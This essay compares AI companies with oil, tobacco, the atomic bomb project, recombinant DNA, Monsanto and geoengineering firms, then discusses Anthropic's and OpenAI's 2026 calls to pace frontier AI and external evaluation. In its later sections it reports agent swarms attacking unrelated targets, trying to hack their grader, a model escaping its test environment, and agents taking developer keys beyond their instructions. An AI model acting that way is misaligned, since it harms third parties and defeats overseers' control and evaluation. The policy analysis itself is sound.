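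Some environmentalists want a smaller economy, and others want plenty of energy from the sun, the wind or nuclear power. A third group accepts that the world will go on burning fossil fuels and tries to make them less harmful, for example by removing sulphur from coal smoke or building pipelines that leak less. AI Impacts compared AI safety researchers to this third group, and thought it would be unsurprising if someone who had worked on pipeline safety went on to found a fracking company.

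The reply called for more people to act like the advocates of solar power, by trying to cure diseases or produce cheap energy directly instead of building AGI to do it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues later made a similar proposal, asking researchers to pursue many specific goals. The two routes are harder to separate in AI than in energy, though. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a highly specific tool, but it came from DeepMind, which was trying to build AGI.

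### What ExxonMobil's scientists projected

People who liken a company to ExxonMobil usually mean that it knew about a danger and denied it. *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested how much ExxonMobil knew. The researchers searched 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists for temperature projections that also stated how much carbon dioxide they assumed. They found 16 projections in 12 documents. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic partners, and had taken the other four from outside research.

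Supran and colleagues digitised the old graphs and compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 at the latest. They counted a projection as accurate if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten of the 16 projections (63 per cent) passed. Four of the six that failed had projected too little warming.

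A good climate model can still get the temperature wrong if people burn more or less fuel than its users assumed. Supran and colleagues therefore also compared the warming with the change in radiative forcing, meaning the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap. By that measure, 12 of the 16 projections were accurate. When they used temperature alone and counted each graph or table once, rather than every scenario in it, 10 of 12 were accurate, which gives the upper figure of 83 per cent.

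Exxon's projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade. Eighteen academic and government projections from about the same period averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C. Exxon's scientists also expected human-caused warming to be detectable by about 2000. In 1995, the United Nations' climate panel announced that it had detected a human effect on the climate.

In public, Exxon's executives treated climate projections as too uncertain to rely on. A 1988 internal memo had recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science. Lee Raymond, the chief executive, said in 1999 that projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said the models were not good enough to show how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, although Exxon's own 1982 projection implied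 a temperature difference of 1.3°C.

Supran and Oreskes had earlier studied ExxonMobil's advertorials, paid newspaper pieces written like editorials. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017), they reported that 81 per cent of these expressed doubt about human-caused climate change and 12 per cent acknowledged it.

ExxonMobil called that earlier study "inaccurate and preposterous" and the people behind it activists. After the 2023 paper, according to Scientific American, a spokesperson said the company's understanding had developed along with other scientists', and that it had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers publicly available. Supran and Oreskes have a stake in the dispute. They disclose that they have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell oil shares. But anyone can repeat the comparison,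 because the documents and the temperature records are public.

The charge against the company concerns what it told people who don't read climate journals. The company is right that it published much of its research, and five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers, but this is a weak defence against that charge.

### Announcing a danger instead of denying it

AI developers have mostly done the opposite of what Raymond did. In a November 2025 CBS News interview, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei said his company worries about losing control of a model, among other things. He also said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies making the decisions. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune (2025)).

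Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, treats AI companies' openness about risk as a new kind of evasion. American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. Other industries copied them, and even the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead talk up possible future dangers to make present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, look small.

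He points out that an American government document of 2016 and a European Commission document of 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. By September 2023 the Commission's president was repeating the extinction warning that company heads had signed in May. The timing fits his theory, since the European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, but ChatGPT had also come out in between and alarmed people, which could also explain the change. At least one executive was worried about AI before he had a company. Alexander points to a 62-page record of an October 2013 debate in which Amodei, who didn't work in technology then, discussed the danger of superintelligence.

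*We've been here before!* (Guest, 2026) argues that AI companies are knowingly misleading the public to sell products, much as tobacco companies did. This seems to conflict with Kayser-Bril's view that the industry has abandoned the tobacco strategy, but both could be true, because a company could overstate what its products may do one day and understate the harm they do now.

A subtler likeness to ExxonMobil, which was frank in journals but misleading in newspapers, is that a developer could be frank about AI in general but reticent about a particular model, even though a regulator would need information about that model. Developers talk more freely about AI ending the world than about what their own models did recently. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs of the Hugging Face break-in in June, but the company disclosed the break-in only in July, and until 2024 its departure terms kept former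 employees quiet.

The word "knew" also fits oil companies better than AI companies. Exxon's scientists used physical models to make projections with error bars, which researchers could later check against measurements. Nobody can check AI company leaders' risk estimates that way. AI developers suspect that their product could be catastrophic, which may be reason enough to stop, but it isn't the kind of knowledge Exxon had by 1982.

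### Steady harm, and harm past a threshold

Each tonne of carbon dioxide from burning oil does a little harm by adding to warming. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagined OpenAI's supporters objecting that AI is different because it becomes dangerous only at a certain point. They would argue that GPT-3 hurt nobody, so companies could build chatbots now and start worrying later.

He answered that chatbots shorten the time left to prepare for AGI. In his revised version of the oil story, environmentalists are on course to have solar power ready by 2045 when ExxonMobil invents a super-oil that will put every major city under water by 2031. The environmentalists would be furious, however nice a statement the company put out.

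The contrast is imperfect, because climate scientists also worry about thresholds, such as the point at which an ice sheet can no longer recover. AI has also already hurt people before reaching its own threshold. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida has sued OpenAI and that the chatbot company Character.AI has settled claims against it.

Still, the difference affects how far a company's promise can be trusted. A company whose product becomes dangerous only later has a better excuse for continuing today and gets less practice at judging when to stop. Anyone could check the predictions of Exxon's scientists against forty years of temperature records, but if most of the harm from AI comes after a threshold, there may be no such record until it is too late to act on it.

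### Stopping a product that people already need

Critics of AI developers are asking society to give up less than critics of oil companies are, unless one counts the diseases that a stronger system might have cured. If every oil company had stopped pumping in 1982, ambulances and tractors would have run out of fuel, but nobody yet depends on a superintelligence. About 300,000 businesses used Anthropic's model Claude by November 2025, according to CBS News, and they could keep using it even if the company never trained a stronger one.

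Oil also shows that critics who wait can find an industry harder to oppose, because communities have come to depend on it. *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence*, published by Resources, observes that coal, oil and gas usually have strong support where companies produce them, because they bring well-paid jobs, royalties for landowners and money for schools. Few towns have such reasons to support AI developers so far, and the data centres that developers need have often met with local opposition.

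In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, argued that people can easily change the course of a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. Oil has reached that stage. AI is somewhere between these two stages, and developers and their critics disagree about how far along it is.

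### Research and lobbying

Oil and AI companies have both paid for serious research on the dangers of their own products. Exxon's climate models were as good as those of academic scientists. Anthropic had about 60 teams working on threats, safeguards and economic effects in late 2025, and Alexander wrote in 2022 that safety teams at AI companies were not merely for appearances. The oil example suggests that outsiders cannot infer from a company's good research whether its executives will act on the results.

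ExxonMobil took a fairly consistent position in its lobbying and funded groups such as the Cato Institute, a think tank that published doubts about climate science. AI developers have taken different positions from one another. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models and made developers liable for some catastrophes. Anthropic, after winning amendments, judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to fight candidates who wanted strict state rules on AI.

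### Why the comparison may be unfair

An oil company can't prevent climate change by getting to the oil first, but some people think an AI company could help prevent harm from AI by building advanced systems first. The careers charity 80,000 Hours argued in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) that a responsible developer could be a huge force for good. It could test its own systems for danger and warn everyone if it found any, or merge with a rival that was about to do something reckless. It could also practise "defensive deployment", using early, still-safe systems to strengthen computer security, watch for risks and speed up safety research before anyone builds something more dangerous.

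If a good AI company exists, comparing it to an oil company is a bad mistake, because weakening it would make a catastrophe more likely. But such a company has to stay near the front of the race without giving others another reason to race, and 80,000 Hours concedes that this "tightrope" seems difficult to walk. The charity thinks a good AI company is possible and leaves readers to judge whether any existing one qualifies. It also finds the simple case against working for these companies very powerful, so its view falls short of an endorsement.

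The comparison may also be unfair to oil companies. Cheap energy has freed billions of people from hard physical labour, and no oil executive has estimated a one-in-four chance that petrol would kill everyone. Some critics therefore prefer to compare AI developers with the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the atomic bomb.

Physicists on the Manhattan Project also considered whether their work could end the world. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. Hans Bethe calculated that it could not, and Teller and two colleagues later confirmed this in a detailed report. Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that the scientists would have stopped if the odds had been worse than about three in a million. Bethe denied that there had ever been any real chance. Unlike alignment researchers,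 the physicists had a definite question and equations that could answer it.

### The atomic scientists, 1945

James Franck, a Nobel laureate who had left Germany in 1933, joined the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory on the condition that, if the United States came close to having a bomb before anyone else, he could put his views on its use to someone at the highest level. In June 1945 he and six colleagues finished the Franck Report. They argued that the United States could not keep the physics secret for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and ruin the trust needed for international control. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb first in a desert or on a barren island, before representatives of many countries.

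The government heard Franck's case but did not change its plans. A panel of four leading physicists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, advised that no technical demonstration was likely to end the war and that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. On 17 July, the day after the first test, Leo Szilard and 69 others at Chicago signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and still refused. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept the petition until 1 August, and Truman probably never saw it. The first bomb fell on Hiroshima on 6 August.

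Many scientists in the petitioners' laboratory shared at least some of their reservations. When its director polled 150 of them that July, only 15 per cent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way would be most effective. The largest group, 46 per cent, chose a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. This option was worded so vaguely that some of them may have pictured an attack like the one on Hiroshima, and others an explosion over an empty bay.

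The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak in public. They campaigned against a bill that would have given the army a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress put a civilian commission in charge instead. They did not stop the arms race, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

This case is a poor match for AI in one obvious way, because a government built the bomb in wartime and no shareholder stood to gain. It is more relevant to the hope that worried employees will restrain a project from within. Franck had negotiated for influence before he started, and most of his colleagues shared at least some of his doubts, but by the summer of 1945 other people controlled the decision.

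### Recombinant DNA, 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object, and Berg put the experiment off.

In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment, including those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists but also some lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions where the estimated risk was higher, but kept a few experiments off limits. Some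 of the precautions relied on weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder, turned this approach into rules for everyone it funded.

Later experience suggested that the scientists had overestimated the danger, and the agency relaxed the rules within a few years. Nobody has traced a disaster to the research. The pause delayed biologists' work by some months, but it probably saved them from harsher laws.

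Critics at the time, including Senator Edward Kennedy, objected that the scientists were making public policy in private. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT while a board of local residents studied them. The board met for months, questioned experts on both sides and let the work go ahead with a few extra conditions. Its work suggests that the public can sometimes give informed consent to a technical project.

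AI researchers have tried to repeat Asilomar. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at the same place and published a set of principles, including one that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Altman and Hassabis both signed, but the race to build AGI continued. Berg had explained in 2008 that his meeting would be hard to repeat because most of the biologists concerned in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many of their successors worked for companies. The biologists had also paused their experiments before there was a product. Genentech, the first company to commercialize recombinant DNA, was founded in 1976.

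### Monsanto and genetically modified crops

Twenty years later, the same science reached farms. The American company Monsanto sold soya seed that could survive its weedkiller, Roundup, and farmers first planted it widely in 1996. That autumn, shipments of American soya arrived in Europe with modified and ordinary beans mixed together. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth, small farmers and many shoppers objected. Some feared for their health or for wildlife, and others disliked one company owning both the seed and the weedkiller used with it. They asked for labels, separate supplies and a moratorium.

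Shoppers accepted some modified foods. From 1996, two British supermarkets sold a purée made from modified tomatoes, and it was popular until the wider controversy over modified food reduced demand. The tins cost less than ordinary purée and were clearly labelled, so shoppers could choose whether to buy the modified kind, which they could not do with the soya.

Monsanto responded with an advertising campaign in Britain in 1998, which seems to have made things worse. Supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients from their own brands, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between 1998 and 2004. In October 1999 Monsanto promised not to sell plants engineered to produce sterile seed, after the head of the Rockefeller Foundation urged it to give them up. That week its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, told a Greenpeace conference that the company had probably irritated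 more people than it had persuaded.

Alexander's *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* overstates the effect of Europe's "ban" on genetically modified crops when it cites the ban as a regulation that effectively stopped an industry. The opposition effectively stopped the industry only in Europe, and even there Spanish farmers still grow a modified maize and livestock eat a great deal of imported modified soya. In the United States, more than nine-tenths of the soya crop is modified.

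It also isn't clear that the critics were right about the danger. A large review by the American National Academies in 2016 found no good evidence that genetically modified foods were less safe to eat than others. An AI developer could cite this as a case in which public fear held back a useful technology. A critic could conclude instead that the company lost customers across a continent because it gave them no choice, when they might have accepted a labeled product.

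### Start-ups that want to dim the sun

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, usually by spreading fine particles in the upper atmosphere. It might work quickly and cheaply, but it could also change rainfall in countries that never agreed to it. If people stopped suddenly after some decades, most of the warming it had masked would return within years. Like an AI developer, a company that plans to do this has a private mission that would affect everyone alive.

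Make Sunsets is an American start-up that releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. One of its founders, Luke Iseman, launched the first two in Mexico in 2022 without asking anyone. Each carried a few grams, far too little to affect the climate. Scientists who study geoengineering were among the angriest critics, partly because they feared that a stunt would discredit their research. In January 2023 the Mexican government announced that it would prohibit such experiments, citing the lack of notice or consent. Iseman defended his haste by saying it was morally wrong not to act. The company carried on in the United States, where in 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its flights.

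Former government physicists founded Stardust, an Israeli-American company, in 2023. It has been developing its own particle to dim the sun, and raised $60 million from investors in October 2025. Stardust said it would deploy the technology only at the request of governments. Critics answered that investors expect a return, which Stardust could earn only if somebody decided to use the technology, so the company would have a reason to lobby for that decision. Some also objected to secrecy and patents on something that would affect the whole atmosphere.

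This closely resembles the situation in AI, where Altman has also said that democratic processes should make the key decisions, while OpenAI builds and owns the technology. Stardust's defenders can also use the AI developers' argument, since someone will probably try geoengineering if the climate gets bad enough, and it may as well be people who have studied the particles.

In an open letter of January 2022, a group of scholars asked governments to agree not to use solar geoengineering at all. They also opposed outdoor experiments, patents and public funding to develop it. Most governments have ignored the letter. A smaller, more local objection worked better. In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents indigenous people in northern Europe, opposed a Harvard test flight in Sweden, even though the flight would not have released any particles. The organisers put off the flight, and Harvard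 ended the project in 2024.

### What changed conduct

The most common objection is lack of consent. The Franck Report called for showing the atomic bomb to other countries before anyone used it, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, wanted a say over research in the city's laboratories, and European shoppers wanted labels on genetically modified food. Complaints about profit appear wherever a company is in charge, and are almost absent from the arguments over the bomb in 1945 and recombinant DNA in 1974. The atomic scientists feared a race above all, as AI's critics do now. Biologists worried about one much less, perhaps because the worst a careful biologist risked was that someone else would publish first.

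Objectors rarely changed anything by argument alone. Biologists did restrain themselves, but they were few, mostly depended on one funder, and were giving up months of work rather than a market. Monsanto made concessions when shops stopped stocking its ingredients. AI developers are less exposed to that kind of pressure, because someone who refuses to use a chatbot may still work for a firm that uses one. Governments stopped or delayed projects in Mexico and Europe, but only within their own borders, and a company can move its balloons or train its model elsewhere.

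Liability has the most mixed record. In 1998, four and a half decades after the meeting at the Plaza, the big American cigarette companies agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to give up billboards and several other kinds of advertising. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* reports that ExxonMobil, despite its early and accurate science, won a 2019 trial in New York over whether it had misled people about climate change. AI companies may have less protection than either industry. Section 230, an American law, shields websites from being sued over what their users post, but Stan reports that courts have refused to apply it to chatbots.

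Lawsuits come after harm has occurred, so they are a better remedy for chatbots that hurt children than for the risk of extinction. No court would exist to award damages after a disaster that killed everyone, and a developer that is already risking its whole value on success has little more to lose from a damages claim. Liability could still help indirectly if the habits that prevent small accidents also prevent large ones.

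### Why these cases can't prove a rule

These cases are famous because something dramatic happened in them, and writers can choose among them to condemn or defend AI developers. Comparisons with tobacco and oil make warnings look wise. In vitro fertilisation is left out of these comparisons, though many doctors and ethicists warned against it in the 1970s, fearing that it would harm children and erode respect for human life. More than ten million healthy people have since been born through it.

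The cases also differ in too many ways. Asilomar involved public scientists, a small field, no product and a danger that turned out to be slight. Its pause held, but nobody can tell from one example which of these features mattered. It is also hard to isolate the cause of Monsanto's troubles in Europe, which began in the year Britain admitted that mad cow disease had probably killed people, when shoppers were unusually ready to distrust official assurances about food.

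A count of many cases is better evidence than a few examples. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, which Guest recommends, collects cases in which harm followed ignored warnings. For its second volume, in 2013, researchers also looked for the opposite mistake. They examined 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a danger that wasn't real, and judged only four to be clear false alarms. This suggests that needless caution is rarer than industries claim. But the list includes only alarms that somebody had complained about. Most concerned chemicals, food and medicines, and none concerned human extinction. A warning of extinction could never be recorded as having proved right, because nobody would survive to record it.

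## The developers' calls to slow down in 2026 and the dispute over their motives

In 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI asked for limits on their own products, unlike oil and tobacco companies, which had spent decades fighting such limits. Both AI companies were seeking money from investors at the time, and people who had wanted a slowdown for years had to decide whether to believe the executives.

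### Amodei's case for pacing

Dario Amodei asked for tougher rules before he asked for slower progress. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) describes a June essay in which he called for mandatory tests for risks from cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The accompanying policy framework, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, went beyond Californian and New York law by requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators. According to The Decoder's summary, developers would report serious security incidents within 15 days, and the authorities could block risky models. Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient one.

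On 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that rules and safety research were no longer enough and that developers had to improve their models more slowly. One of his two reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He thought that this progress, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems.

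The other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that scored its performance. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He did not treat the attack as OpenAI's failure alone, since milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

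His first reason has held up well so far. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR's researchers attributed much of the increase to help from AI. The botnet forecast covers the period until September 2027.

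Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

- Each leading developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, whatever its rivals did.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some useful forms of cooperation are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
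- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, above all China, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

He still thought that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He called current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" and wrote that studying them for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

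Amodei's reasoning is close to the race argument that Scott Alexander considered in 2023, and it faces the same objection from people who thought alignment researchers already had plenty to do. Researchers will always be able to learn more from next year's models than from this year's, so Amodei needed another reason to stop waiting, which the Hugging Face attack provided.

### How rivals and the White House responded

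The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that Sam Altman had already discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting. After it appeared, Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation, according to Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Elon Musk also responded favourably. So did Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, writes Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter post on the essays. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed.

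By then OpenAI had already stopped some of its own work once. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The Associated Press dates that pause to July, when OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September. According to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026), the company had disclosed hours earlier that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching American government websites. In one case the agents found developer keys for Department of Education data. In another they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. OpenAI promised to resume training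 "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It later said that the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and gave a different cause, a research model that had gained limited internet access. If those dates are right, the company announced the pause five days after it began and ended it six days after the announcement. OpenAI has said that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

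Three days after announcing the second pause, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour, according to Beaumont (2026) in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

President Trump opposed a slowdown, telling reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China by a lot. He called talk of a risk to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, blamed the calls to slow down on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

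On 29 September, Trump gathered the industry's leaders to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that he called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, promising "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as the companies pressing ahead and policing themselves. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

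### Five principles for a law

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation that would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Developers assess the risks of a frontier model whenever they begin training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
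- Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models and can block both a release and an internal training run.
- Outside evaluators work inside the companies, as supervisors do in some banks.
- Developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one.
- A qualified agency blocks the training or release of models that pass set thresholds of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

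In September he had also considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. He now preferred thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer. He wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect developers from lawsuits. Parekh points out that testing and thresholds together nearly amount to a licence to train, which is the most far-reaching idea in the essay and got the least attention.

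Amodei still opposed a full pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He did not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expected great benefits from it, and thought it could be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the wish to keep people in control was a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They proposed limits that would change over time, and wanted developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in a short comment with the same title, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since having to prove safety at each threshold would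 be a real limit if someone other than the developer judged the proof. But Altman and Brockman did not name anyone to do that, whereas Amodei asked Congress for an agency with the power to stop a training run.

### Objections to the plan

The first essay drew criticism within days from people who agreed that the race was dangerous. Dave Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, accepted Amodei's point about a race to the bottom but objected to who would be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argued that Amodei was asking the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, through proposals that all benefited Anthropic and that Anthropic could revise when they got in its way.

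Karpf was particularly doubtful about the evaluators. Banks have supervisors in their offices because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that enforcement, he wrote, the arrangement looks more like Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraudulent accounts it approved. Pay was another concern, because Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn as much, the money will come from people invested in Anthropic's success, but if they earn a fifth of that for similar work at the next desk, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic.

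In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) made a similar case against METR, the group Amodei had named as an example. METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges compared this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated people at a client would have a conflict of interest. He also argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it had.

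METR's work since then supports part of this criticism. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had used this right to remove most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster.

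But METR also published a conclusion that was surely unwelcome to Anthropic, that the company's progress had sped up about twofold, and said separately that its August risk report had understated the acceleration. Friends of the company were evidently willing to contradict it. METR had also negotiated the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust, which they would not know from a company's own report. Karpf's objection about power still stands, because METR could not order Anthropic to slow down.

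Anthropic hired a second evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them. By Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it. But Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has an interest in the industry's growth even if it owns no Anthropic shares.

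Other critics thought the calls to slow down changed the subject. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the companies were more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres, surveillance, hacking or war. "These systems are already used to kill people," she said of military AI (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Some evidence for this comes from the week Coxon resigned. In *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, Shultz (2026) complained that Coxon's posts and a mathematical breakthrough had overshadowed two investigations, one into the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies and the other into Anthropic's monitoring of activists who oppose rapid AI development.

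Shoker's charge applies less well to hacking than to war. Amodei built much of his first essay around a hacking incident that had already happened, and outside evaluators could investigate present misconduct as easily as future danger. But Amodei proposed no new limit on selling models to the military, and a slower schedule for new models would not change existing contracts.

Many people who share his fear of self-improving AI were not satisfied either. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on such AI, and Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company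 in recent months, and that some blamed it for pushing the industry closer to AI that builds AI.

### Three explanations, and what each would predict

Skeptics usually say either that the warnings are a sales pitch aimed at customers and investors, or that the companies want regulatory capture, meaning rules they shape to serve their own interests. The experts, analysts and former government evaluators who spoke to the Associated Press combined the two explanations, linking the warnings to the coming stock listings and to the companies' wish to set the terms of their own safety rules.

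Nobody can read an executive's mind, but the explanations lead to different expectations about conduct.

| Explanation | What executives said before they had a product | What they ask governments for | What they give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere fear | Much the same warnings | Rules that bind their own company, even where a rival might gain | Time, revenue or their lead |
| Marketing | Little about danger | Attention, and few rules with any force | Nothing that would worry investors |
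| Regulatory capture | Little about danger | Rules that burden newcomers more than established companies, or that replace stricter ones | Only what they do already, so that the law will copy it |

More than one explanation can be true at once, and different explanations can fit different people. An executive may be frightened and also notice that fear helps sales. The table is still useful for testing the claim that the fear is fake, which cynics make most often and which is the easiest to check.

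### What they said before they had companies

Alexander argued in October that the cynical accounts are "clearly false", mainly because the leaders gave the same warnings before they had anything to sell. Amodei was already debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013. In July 2017, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and the researcher Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. He worried about an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, but hoped they could be made to cooperate.

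That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to The New Yorker's investigation, as quoted by Alexander, Hedley gave executives a presentation on avoiding a "catastrophic" arms race. He proposed a coalition of AI developers that would eventually coordinate with an international body like NATO. Amodei proposed much the same idea nine years later, in the second and third steps of his 2026 plan.

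Musk and Altman have records similar to Amodei's. Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in October 2014, more than a year before OpenAI existed. In February 2015 Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI to build it. These statements were very early for sales pitches, although Altman was investing in technology companies at the time and may already have been thinking about starting one.

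The same history is less flattering to OpenAI as a whole. Hedley recalled that Brockman did not see how a coalition would help the company beat its competitors, and kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one man's memory of an old disagreement, but Brockman later helped fund a political group to fight strict state rules on AI, and in November 2026 he signed OpenAI's essay on limiting superintelligence. Altman and Brockman may have signed the essay for different reasons.

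### What outsiders' fears can show

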